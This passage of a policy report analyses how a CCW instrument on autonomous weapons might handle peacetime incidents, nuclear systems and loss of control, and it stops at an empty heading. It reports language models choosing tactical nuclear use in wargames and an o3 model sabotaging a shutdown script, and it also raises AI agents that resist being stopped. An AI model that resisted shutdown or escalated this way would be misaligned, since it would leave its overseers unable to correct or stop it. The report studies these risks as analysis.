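In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses between their navies, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, and requires them to signal their intentions when they operate close together. It also requires the two navies to meet every year to review incidents. It does not limit how many ships either side may have, which probably made it easier to accept. The two countries kept it in force for the rest of the Cold War.

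An agreement like this fits the encounter at the reef much better than the September elements do, because it applies in peacetime and deals with manoeuvres that look like attacks. But it would need some updating. The 1972 text defines a warship as a ship commanded by a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew", so it may not cover an uncrewed boat. Its signals are also designed for someone on the bridge to read, so the agreement would need signals that software can recognise, and the two navies would have to test that their software recognises them.

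Hotlines would help after the shot. Blue could tell Green within minutes that it had not ordered the attack and was recalling its other boats, though actually recalling them would be more convincing than the call. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A hotline is also too slow to stop an exchange that lasts for seconds.

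Notification would work earlier. If Blue announced that autonomous boats would patrol the reef on certain days, Green could keep its frigate away or put its own boats on a cautious setting. The announcement could also say whether the boats may fire without an order, which players in the RAND game tried to convey through their settings, but Green couldn't check whether that statement was true. In disputed waters, a country may also refuse to acknowledge a notice because acknowledging it could look like accepting the other country's claim.

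The most direct solution would be rules written for autonomous vessels and aircraft. Two rivals could agree on minimum distances, on markings or radio signals that identify a boat as uncrewed, and on a ban on firing without a human order in peacetime. The ban would have prevented Blue's shot. It would also be the hardest rule to verify, since anyone could change the setting in a few seconds. But each side would have its own reason to comply, because neither wants a software fault to start a war.

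### Could the November mandate admit them?

On a plain reading, the mandate does not cover most of these measures, because it is about humanitarian law and a hotline does not apply that law. Britain praised the CCW in September for "grounding these discussions in international humanitarian law", according to the United Nations transcript.

But the mandate leaves some room for measures between militaries. The experts are to consider what would help states implement the law, and a government could argue that navies need to share information about accidents to test their weapons properly. The text that the Review Conference endorsed also covers more than elements of an instrument. The UN record of the 2023 mandate shows that the experts' earlier task included "other possible measures", and the chair presented his final text as both. Voluntary measures between militaries would fit more naturally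 under "other possible measures" than in a protocol. The United States might support a modest version, since it had already proposed a voluntary exchange of national practice to build confidence.

The easiest addition would be a directory of contacts. The UN has a similar arrangement for cyber security, where governments also struggle to tell an accident from an attack. Governments spent part of a meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026 on confidence-building measures and a directory of contact points, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. A CCW instrument could ask each country to name an office that answers questions about incidents with autonomous weapons. Countries could do this without revealing where their forces are or how their software works. The directory would have given the captain of Green's frigate a reason to wait for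 an explanation, though it would not have stopped Blue's boat.

Anything more ambitious would probably fail under the consensus rule. Russia also said in September that discussing autonomous weapons in other international forums would be "counterproductive". If other governments accepted that, stability between rivals would not be on any agenda, but they have not. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe UN discussions that have added a new forum on military uses of AI. That forum would not have to start from humanitarian law.

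Two rival navies can also act without a forum. The 1972 agreement had only two parties, so they did not have to persuade more than a hundred other governments. But they had to talk to each other regularly, and countries on bad terms often stop doing that first.

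## Would an instrument reach nuclear weapons and the systems around them?

A CCW instrument would almost certainly leave out nuclear weapons, the networks that control them and the software used to advise leaders on using them. It could cover conventional autonomous weapons that attack nuclear forces, such as an underwater drone that hunts missile submarines. The September 2026 elements would apply to that drone but would not prohibit using it to sink a submarine.

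| System | Is it a conventional weapon? | Does it choose its own targets? | Could a CCW instrument cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon on an autonomous vehicle, such as Russia's Poseidon | No | Not if a human chose the target before launch | Almost certainly not |
| Automation inside nuclear command and control | No, it serves nuclear weapons | Only if software can order a launch | Almost certainly not |
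| Software that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis | It is not a weapon | No, it recommends | No |
| Conventional autonomous weapon that attacks nuclear forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian underwater vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead and runs on a small reactor. Vladimir Putin unveiled it in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. The reactor would let it cross an ocean, and it would have to steer itself most of the way because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

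The agreed characterization, though, depends on who chooses the target, not on who steers. If officers program Poseidon to hit a particular port, they have chosen the target, and the vehicle is no more autonomous in the CCW's sense than a ballistic missile.

But Putin also said in 2018 that Poseidon could attack aircraft carrier groups. Carriers move, so a vehicle that set out days earlier would have to find them and tell them apart from other ships. If its software did that without help, Poseidon would fit the wording of the characterization. It would still be a nuclear weapon, so the CCW could regulate it only if a treaty on "conventional" weapons can cover nuclear ones.

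### Can a treaty on "conventional" weapons cover nuclear ones?

The CCW doesn't define "conventional", but the word is in its title, and Article 8 lets parties propose new protocols on "other categories of conventional weapons". The UN has treated nuclear weapons as separate from conventional ones since 1948, when its commission on conventional armaments decided that atomic, radioactive and lethal chemical and biological weapons were outside its mandate. On an ordinary reading, then, the CCW doesn't allow a protocol on nuclear weapons.

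The argument for including nuclear weapons is that humanitarian law applies to every weapon. The International Court of Justice concluded in a 1996 advisory opinion that it applies to nuclear weapons, and the United States, Russia and Britain had all accepted this in their submissions. If a protocol only spells out what humanitarian law already requires when a machine selects targets, there seems to be little reason to exempt weapons that carry nuclear warheads.

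Those governments, however, distinguish general principles from the new rules in a treaty. When Britain and France joined Additional Protocol I, both declared that its new rules did not regulate nuclear weapons. The United States had said the same when it signed. All three would very likely attach a similar declaration to a CCW protocol, even one that never mentioned nuclear weapons.

The Group of Governmental Experts also considered limiting its text explicitly. In December 2025 its characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems opened with "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in brackets because delegations had not agreed on the phrase. Deleting it would not extend the text to nuclear weapons, since the limit in Article 8 would remain.

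The parties could probably extend the treaty to cover nuclear weapons and the systems around them if they all agreed. But eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties, and under the consensus rule a single objection would block the extension.

The boundary is less clear for vehicles that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Suppose a navy builds an autonomous submarine that carries conventional torpedoes on one patrol and a nuclear torpedo on the next. A protocol would apply to the first patrol but probably not to the second. A rival that detected the submarine could not tell whether its owner thought the protocol applied, and would have to plan for the nuclear torpedo.

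### Automation inside nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the network of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Parts of it have been automatic for decades. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

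The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which leaders could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military leadership, the authority to launch would pass to officers in a bunker, who were the last human check.

If software replaced those officers, the system would closely resemble an autonomous weapon, because it would detect an attack, choose targets from a list and fire missiles without anyone intervening. Read literally, the characterization could cover the software and missiles together, but the CCW's scope would exclude the missiles because they are nuclear. If a human still gave the launch order, the characterization probably wouldn't cover the system at all.

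A government might still have a reason to automate, because automated systems may make a nuclear threat more believable by reducing human control. Schwartz and Horowitz found this in recent experiments, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). A rival may doubt that a president would order retaliation after losing the capital, but it has less reason to doubt that an automated system would retaliate. Reduced human control would also make a false alarm like the one in 1983 much more dangerous.

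### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

Governments are more likely to use AI to advise leaders than to let it launch missiles. A decision-support system might combine reports from satellites and radars, estimate whether an attack is real and recommend a response. It doesn't fire anything, so it falls outside the characterization of an autonomous weapon, however much it influences the decision. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command and control, warns that AI-driven decision-making could shorten the time for action and response. AI could also give leaders more time, by checking an alarm against other data more quickly than a duty officer can.

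Payne's study is the most detailed recent test of how language models handle such a crisis. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

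In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached. This matters because a missile warning imposes a very short deadline.

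Nuclear strikes were uncommon, however, in an earlier experiment with older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, with one model playing all eight fictional countries in each run. All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. Most of the nuclear strikes came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

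The two studies do not show that models became more willing to use nuclear weapons between 2024 and 2026. Payne's games all started with two nuclear rivals in a confrontation, whereas some of Rivera's started with no conflict. Payne's 21 games are also too few to estimate a rate for real crises, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

A bigger problem, as in wargames with human players, is that nothing real was at stake, and the models may have identified the scenario as a game. The games had no matching group of human players, so Payne could not show that people given the same instructions would have been more careful. An adviser also works differently from a leader, because a president could ignore the model's recommendation, ask for others, or ask the model to argue against its own.

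Still, the simulations are a good reason to test any model, particularly under time pressure, before a government uses it in this role, because they show that a model can treat battlefield nuclear use as an ordinary option in at least some settings. They do not strengthen the case for a CCW clause, because a rule about weapons that select targets would not apply to a model that writes advice.

### Pledges, resolutions and review conferences

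The main commitments on AI and nuclear weapons were made outside the CCW. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have pledged human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Both statements appear in the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, which cites no similar pledge from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

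The two formulas differ in how they apply to decision-support systems. Under the Chinese and American wording, a president who gives the order after reading only an AI summary has kept human control. The French and British wording also covers actions that inform the decision, so it could require people to check the warning data. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions are critical. Outsiders cannot verify either pledge.

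Mexico introduced the resolution in October 2025 and told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the text created no new process and cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The resolution nonetheless "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until governments eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar AI from starting a decision to use those weapons on its own. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

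The committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the UN voting record. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, noted that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

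The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to UN Press. Russia and the United States voted against that one too. The text on nuclear systems got 49 fewer votes than the broader resolution. This means many governments were willing to discuss military AI but would not support a demand about nuclear command.

Four of the governments that withheld support had already promised human control in some form, and withholding support doesn't mean that a government wants machines to launch missiles. The resolution goes further than the Chinese and American pledge because it covers whole command and communications systems, parts of which have long run automatically. A government could object to that and still insist that only its president may order a strike. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian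 think tank, blames the resolution's limits on rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In early November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting his country's initiative. He said it aimed to keep humans involved in every decision to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*).

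A month later, the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference with a similar call. They urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about adding AI to command systems. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

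The membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) suits this purpose better. It includes the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, though not India, Pakistan or Israel, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) assesses the treaty's 2026 review cycle, in which AI was a subject. But NPT review conferences also work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Any member could therefore block an NPT text on AI, as in the CCW, although nobody could object that nuclear weapons were outside the treaty's scope.

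All these commitments deal with how a government controls its own nuclear weapons, and none limits how it may use conventional weapons against another country's nuclear weapons.

### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Submarines are the usual guarantee. Britain has four missile submarines and normally keeps one on patrol, so sinking that boat would destroy nearly every nuclear weapon Britain had ready to fire.

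Autonomous anti-submarine weapons have existed since at least 1979, when the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a mine moored deep underwater that listened for submarines and fired a torpedo at them. It identified, selected and engaged its target without an operator, so it would have met the 2026 characterization. A modern version could move, stay out for months and work in a group.

Finding a submarine in the open ocean would still be hard. A drone that could detect one by sound from 5 kilometres away, travelling at 9 kilometres an hour, would search about 2,200 square kilometres a day. Covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres once a day would take about 460 such drones, and a nuclear submarine can easily outrun them. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that drones threaten submarines mainly near ports and in narrow straits, unless the drones become much cheaper or their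 sensors much better.

The elements would do little to limit the search for submarines. An unarmed drone that follows a submarine is not a weapon, and if it passes the submarine's position to a frigate whose captain decides to fire, a human has selected the target. The elements would clearly cover the search only if the drones could attack by themselves. Yet tracking alone could alarm the country that owns the submarine, which might disperse its other nuclear forces or consider using them before it loses them.

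Even then, the elements would rule out very little. The drone would need a legal review, and its navy would probably have to limit where and how long it searched. But a missile submarine is a warship like the *Belgrano*, and sinking one in wartime would normally be lawful. A lawyer might argue that proportionality should count the civilians who would die in a nuclear reply. Most lawyers would probably answer that the reply is the enemy's decision and not a direct effect of the attack.

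Deactivation is the measure that would matter most underwater, because a commander can't easily reach a submerged drone by radio. A strict requirement that the weapon be recallable would rule out many long missions. But the December 2025 wording accepted a self-destruct timer instead. If the two sides agreed a ceasefire on the third day of a ten-day mission, a drone with only a timer could keep hunting for another week.

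Early-warning radars, which detect incoming missiles, are easier to find than submarines. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one at Armavir in Russia, and American officials told Ukraine they were worried. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones against air bases that housed Russia's long-range bombers. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had less reason to see the damage as preparation for a nuclear strike than if a nuclear power had attacked.

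Russia's published nuclear doctrine lists, among the conditions for possible nuclear use, attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on US nuclear command and warning systems in a similar list. An autonomous weapon could therefore comply fully with the September elements and still carry out an attack that the targeted state has publicly said could lead it to use nuclear weapons.

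### A rule on human authorization

A CCW instrument could prohibit autonomous weapon attacks on missile submarines, missile silos or early-warning radars unless a person has identified the specific target and approved the attack. A government could still decide to attack these targets, but it could not send a drone to search for enemy submarines and attack one without that approval.

The rule would fit the CCW reasonably well. It would restrict the use of a conventional weapon, and the experts had already asked states in earlier drafts to limit the types of target these weapons may engage. Humanitarian law also has a precedent for protecting military targets because of what an attack might set off. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release dangerous forces and kill many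 civilians. Supporters could argue that the risk of nuclear war justifies a much milder restriction. Opponents would reply that Article 56 deals with water and radiation released by the attack itself, not with an enemy's retaliation.

Writing the list would be difficult. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and many fighter jets can carry either kind of bomb. A list of everything that can deliver a nuclear weapon would cover a large part of several air forces, and no military at war would accept it. A list limited to missile submarines, silos, and fixed warning radars would be more realistic. The weapon would also have to recognise what is on the list, and an underwater drone may not be able to distinguish a missile submarine from an attack submarine by sound. Requiring approval to attack any submarine would be safer, but navies would resist this because the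 drones could not easily contact their operators.

Outsiders could not verify compliance, because after an attack the victim could not tell whether an officer had approved it or a drone had acted alone. But each government would have its own reason to comply, as it would with a peacetime ban on firing without a human order.

The nuclear-armed states would probably object to the word "nuclear" more than to the restriction itself. None of them voted for the non-binding 2025 resolution, and any of the eight that are parties to the CCW could block the clause. A clause that mentioned only "strategic warning systems" and submarines might have a slightly better chance. It could also start as a voluntary measure, which would avoid some of the dispute about the treaty's scope.

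Two rivals could agree outside the CCW to require human approval for autonomous attacks on a class of target. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those sites every January. The agreement covers reactors and fuel plants but not missiles or submarines, whose locations neither side would reveal. An agreement on autonomous weapons wouldn't require them to share locations, because the promise would apply to every target in the class, wherever it was.

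## Would these rules prevent loss of control?

Rules like the September 2026 elements could limit the damage when an autonomous weapon behaves in unintended ways, though less than earlier drafts would have. They would not apply to software that recommends targets, even when the people approving its recommendations can't keep up. They also would not apply to an AI system that is not part of a weapon and starts pursuing aims nobody gave it.

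### What delegations mean by it

People use "loss of control" for at least three problems:

- A weapon malfunctions or does something its users did not expect, such as attacking a tractor it has classified as a tank.
- People remain formally in charge but can't follow or correct what machines are doing, as when an officer has half a minute to approve each target.
- An AI system pursues aims its operators did not give it, and may resist when they try to stop it.

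The December 2025 text doesn't use the phrase "loss of control", so the best guide to what delegations mean by it is the dangers their rules address. Most of those rules are about malfunction. The GGE on LAWS asked states to test their weapons, limit the weapons' effects and keep a way to switch them off. It addressed the risk of humans being overwhelmed mainly in one line on automation bias, and it wrote nothing about machines with aims of their own. China came close to that subject with its criterion about weapons that learn beyond what people expected.

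The ICRC takes a wider view. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) quotes Laurent Gisel, a senior ICRC lawyer, who worries that armies now create and attack targets faster than people can properly check them. The ICRC's statement after the Review Conference came closer to addressing the problem of machines with their own aims, because it mentioned AI acting outside its developers' control.

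### Two cases from Ukraine

The most detailed reports of autonomous weapons killing people describe two cases from the war in Ukraine, and both are less clear than the headlines suggested.

In June 2026, Ukrainian forces were reported to have tested a swarm of ten drones two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. At least two soldiers reportedly died. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said his team could launch the swarm and be sure that "everything will be dead" within the zone it had picked (Asser Institute, *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules*, 2026). The Ukrainian government has not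 confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to describe his product as deadly.

If the account is true, these drones easily fit the CCW's characterization of an autonomous weapon. But it isn't obvious that anyone lost control of them, because they apparently did what their makers wanted. The legal worry is the word "everything", which could include a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

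The other case is a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the Russian drones had cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have steered them, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars inside similar drones. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code, which they said showed what kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

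All of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. They showed the reporters wreckage from two other drones, but the article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that this drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and that its debris killed them. If so, they died because of a flying error, regardless of which target the software had selected.

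Even the drone's legal status is debatable. Investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the drone selects what to hit, such as a propane tank. Russia could say that a human had already chosen the target and the drone had only chosen the aim point, as some guided missiles have long done. And if an officer sent the drone to a petrol station that served only civilians, that decision was worse than the drone's selection of what to hit there.

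Both armies are moving in this direction. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. So far, drones have used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target an operator has chosen.

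### A learning weapon that has lost its radio link

In both cases, the drones flew without any human contact, as their builders intended. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link to many drones before they reach a target, but a drone that can finish the attack alone doesn't need the link.

An autonomous drone's target recogniser is usually a neural network, a program that engineers train on thousands of labelled pictures to score how closely a new picture resembles, say, a military truck. The drone attacks if the score passes a threshold. The engineers set the threshold but don't write the rule that produces the score, and they often can't explain why a particular tractor scored high enough to be attacked.

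An army might send ten such drones, with one warhead each, into a box of four square kilometres for 20 minutes. The commander can't anticipate which vehicles they will hit, but has limited the effects to ten explosions inside the box. The limits on area and duration probably survived the September cuts, but the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit was removed. That ban would have mattered if a road full of refugees crossed the box. General humanitarian law may still forbid that attack. Under the elements, however, the commander's uncertainty is no longer a reason in itself to keep the drones on the ground.

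Testing is difficult because a recogniser can score well on a test range and still make many mistakes in the field. Suppose it flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On a range with 100 of each, it flags 95 military trucks and one civilian truck. On a road with 20 military trucks and 2,000 civilian ones, it flags 19 military trucks and 20 civilian ones. More than half of the trucks it flags are now civilian, although its error rates haven't changed. These figures are invented, but any weapon that searches for rare targets among common objects has this problem. The December text called for realistic simulations, and a good tester would include roads where civilian trucks far outnumber military ones.

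Rare failures also take many trials to find. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the weapon fails less than about once in 100 trials. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Those results may no longer apply if the software changes or there is snow on the ground.

The rule against self-modification would have affected today's drones less than its wording suggests. Engineers normally freeze a network before launch, because training it takes far more computing power and labelled data than a small drone carries. A frozen network can still fail when the surroundings change. Larger changes happen when somebody installs a new version between missions, and negotiators dropped the request to review those as well. The rule would have mattered more for a future weapon that kept learning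 during a month-long patrol.

No one can remotely deactivate or recall a drone that has no antenna, so for such drones the December wording would have relied on a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism. Small attack drones already have a crude version of this, because their batteries run out. An army that bought autonomous drones to beat jamming will not agree to a stricter rule that makes them break off an attack whenever they lose contact, because an enemy could then disarm the whole fleet with a jammer.

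Negotiators removed predictability and reliability from the draft. A weapon is predictable if its users can say beforehand what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it does so consistently. The adopted text mostly calls for people to be able to understand the weapon's use and effects. An army that knows its drone hits the wrong vehicle one time in five understands the drone's effects, but could hardly have called it "adequately" reliable, as the July draft required. Anyone who objects to such a drone now has to argue from the general rules on distinction and precautions.

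According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting, the Pentagon's 2023 directive has provisions similar to several that negotiators deleted in Geneva. American weapons may therefore face a stricter test at home than the elements would impose. That could soon change, because President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The update was due within 90 days, but his administration had not published one by late September.

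### What developers and researchers say about reliability

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its Claude models, so it had its own reasons for what it published, but Amodei's statement also acknowledged a limitation of the company's own product.

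OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon days later. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, so a drone that has lost its link could not use them. It also said that the Pentagon would not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The second limit depends on that policy, and Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the main directive that sets it.

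Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies robotics at George Mason University, went further in a December 2025 conference paper. She argued that governments should ban generative AI from controlling any weapon because it is too prone to error.

These warnings concern large general-purpose models, whereas the drones over Zaporizhzhia apparently carried much smaller programs for recognising objects. Developers have also released stronger models since. But nobody can show that a model is reliable enough for a weapon until someone defines how reliable it must be, and the elements leave that to each government. Gisel adds that some military systems come from technology companies that are far from any battlefield and didn't always design them for war.

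### A thousand targets in a day

A decision-support system falls outside the characterization because it only lists targets. An officer approves a building from the list, and then a crew fires. Humanitarian law governs that attack like any other, but the elements add no further rules for it.

The American war with Iran in 2026 shows how much this leaves out. The US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), citing the Washington Post. "Identify" could mean anything from proposing new targets to sorting files on sites analysts had known about for years. Small Wars Journal writes that in American practice AI may help detect and prioritise targets, while a human keeps authority over the decision to attack.

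How much control that authority gives people depends on time and staff. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If a hundred teams shared the work around the clock, each would have almost two and a half hours per target, which is enough to check the imagery and look for a school nearby. Five teams would have about seven minutes per target. The published accounts don't include the number of reviewers, so we can't tell from them whether people were really in control.

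People also check less carefully in war. Gisel points out that they trust machines more when tired, stressed or in a hurry. Gault cites Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

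In September the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The closest wording to this in the December text asked for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Keeping the requirement would not have covered the software used against Iran, because the text covered only autonomous weapons.

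This produces an odd boundary. The elements may cover a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, even if its crew has understood its behaviour for decades, but they don't cover a system that sends exhausted officers the names of a thousand potential targets a day, because an officer presses a button to approve each one.

### AI systems that are not weapons

An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing code, sending messages and running other software. If an agent broke into an electricity company's network without being told to, no commander would have launched anything, and there would usually be no weapon in the CCW's sense. Some lawyers treat malicious code as a weapon if it can kill, perhaps by opening a dam, but most cyber operations steal information or disrupt services and fall well outside a text about lethal weapons. The elements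 also place duties on states, parties to a conflict and the individuals who use weapons, but not on a company that trains a general-purpose model.

No weapon is known to have pursued its own aims in combat. A program that scores pictures of propane tanks does not form plans that it could hide from its operator. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told the best-known story of an armed drone attacking its operator, but he later explained that it was a thought experiment.

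The danger is less remote if an army puts a general-purpose model in charge of a group of drones. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and told it to allow a script to shut down its computer. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the script and carried on. It may have learned in training to finish tasks whatever got in the way, and newer models have replaced it. But the result casts doubt on the deactivation measure, which works only if the weapon carries out the order. A separate circuit that disarms the warhead and that the AI software cannot access would be much safer than an instruction to the model.

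An agent, or a human hacker, could also take over somebody else's drones. Under the 2019 guiding principles, states should consider protection against hacking and false data when they develop these weapons. The December text did not repeat this, although few governments would want to oppose such protection publicly.

### The case for human control as a first barrier

Supporters of the elements can argue that the same limits contain failures with different causes. If a drone carries one warhead, flies for 20 minutes and can't leave one valley, it does about the same damage whether snow disrupted its sensors, a hacker redirected it or it learned a strange objective in training. Commanders are also legally responsible for the weapons they deploy, so an officer who can't explain what a drone will do has a personal reason to refuse it. The training may also help outside autonomous weapons, since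 an army that teaches officers about automation bias in those weapons will probably mention it when they work from target lists.

The case against these rules is that an army can satisfy the duties while controlling very little. Kokhanovskyy's drones, as he describes them, would meet a limit on area because somebody selected the area. On Italy's reading, human control can consist of limits that a commander set before launch, so selecting the area might also count as control.

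Outsiders can't check what happened either. The Chasiv Yar drones reportedly had a "Terminator mode" that someone could switch on, so the same aircraft could have been under human control the day before. Drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and Small Wars Journal warns that this makes violations harder to verify and "easier to deny". Wreckage helps somewhat, since the missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia are good evidence that nobody could have intervened. But an antenna would not have proved that anyone was using it, and encryption would have kept investigators from reading the code.

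León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, would put less emphasis on human control and more on legal consequences when it is absent. He wants enforceable duties on states that deploy unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that develop them. Nobody would then have to prove what a commander intended, which may be impossible when the commander did not know what the weapon would hit. But the CCW has no court or other body to hear claims.

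The duties probably reduce malfunctions in armies that intend to follow them, but they do much less to restrain an army that wants to evade them. They also give rivals no good way to tell which kind of army they face.

### Additions that would matter most

Test standards would make the biggest difference, and the CCW already has a model for them. Its 1996 mines protocol allows no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted that protocol, so it is hard to argue that reliability standards don't belong in the CCW.

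A similar annex for autonomous weapons could set a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong objects and list the conditions for testing, such as a lost link, bad weather, decoys and a realistic amount of civilian traffic. A mine's timer is far easier to test than a drone's ability to tell whether a truck is a target, so the experts might agree on common test methods first and set pass marks later. The tests would also have to be compulsory. In March, Stop Killer Robots called for the measures covering a weapon's whole life to be made mandatory (*Box IV*, 2026).

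A recall rule could depend on how long a weapon operates. A drone that flies for 20 minutes does not need one. A vessel that patrols for weeks should stop attacking unless it receives a signal from its operators at fixed intervals, and its targeting software should not be able to reset the timer that enforces this. Navies would object because they run long underwater missions, but a fault could also go unnoticed longest on those missions.

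Protocol V is a useful precedent for incident reporting. It requires armies, as far as practicable, to record the explosive munitions they use and to share that information after the fighting. For autonomous weapons, the record could include the software version, the time of the last human contact and the images that led to each attack. Armies would want to keep those records secret during a war, but they could publish a short code calculated from each record, which reveals nothing about its contents but would expose any later change. This wouldn't stop someone from falsifying the record at the start, and a drone that explodes may destroy its record unless it transmits something first.

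Decision-support systems need a different test, because the weak point is the person. Airports check their baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray display. An army could similarly add known false targets to its target lists and count how many its officers reject. If the officers approve nearly all of them, human review is not working, even if every approval is signed. The experts' mandate doesn't cover decision-support systems, but an army could start this testing now without anyone else's consent.

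## Can the CCW produce a binding protocol by 2028, and would a treaty made elsewhere do better?

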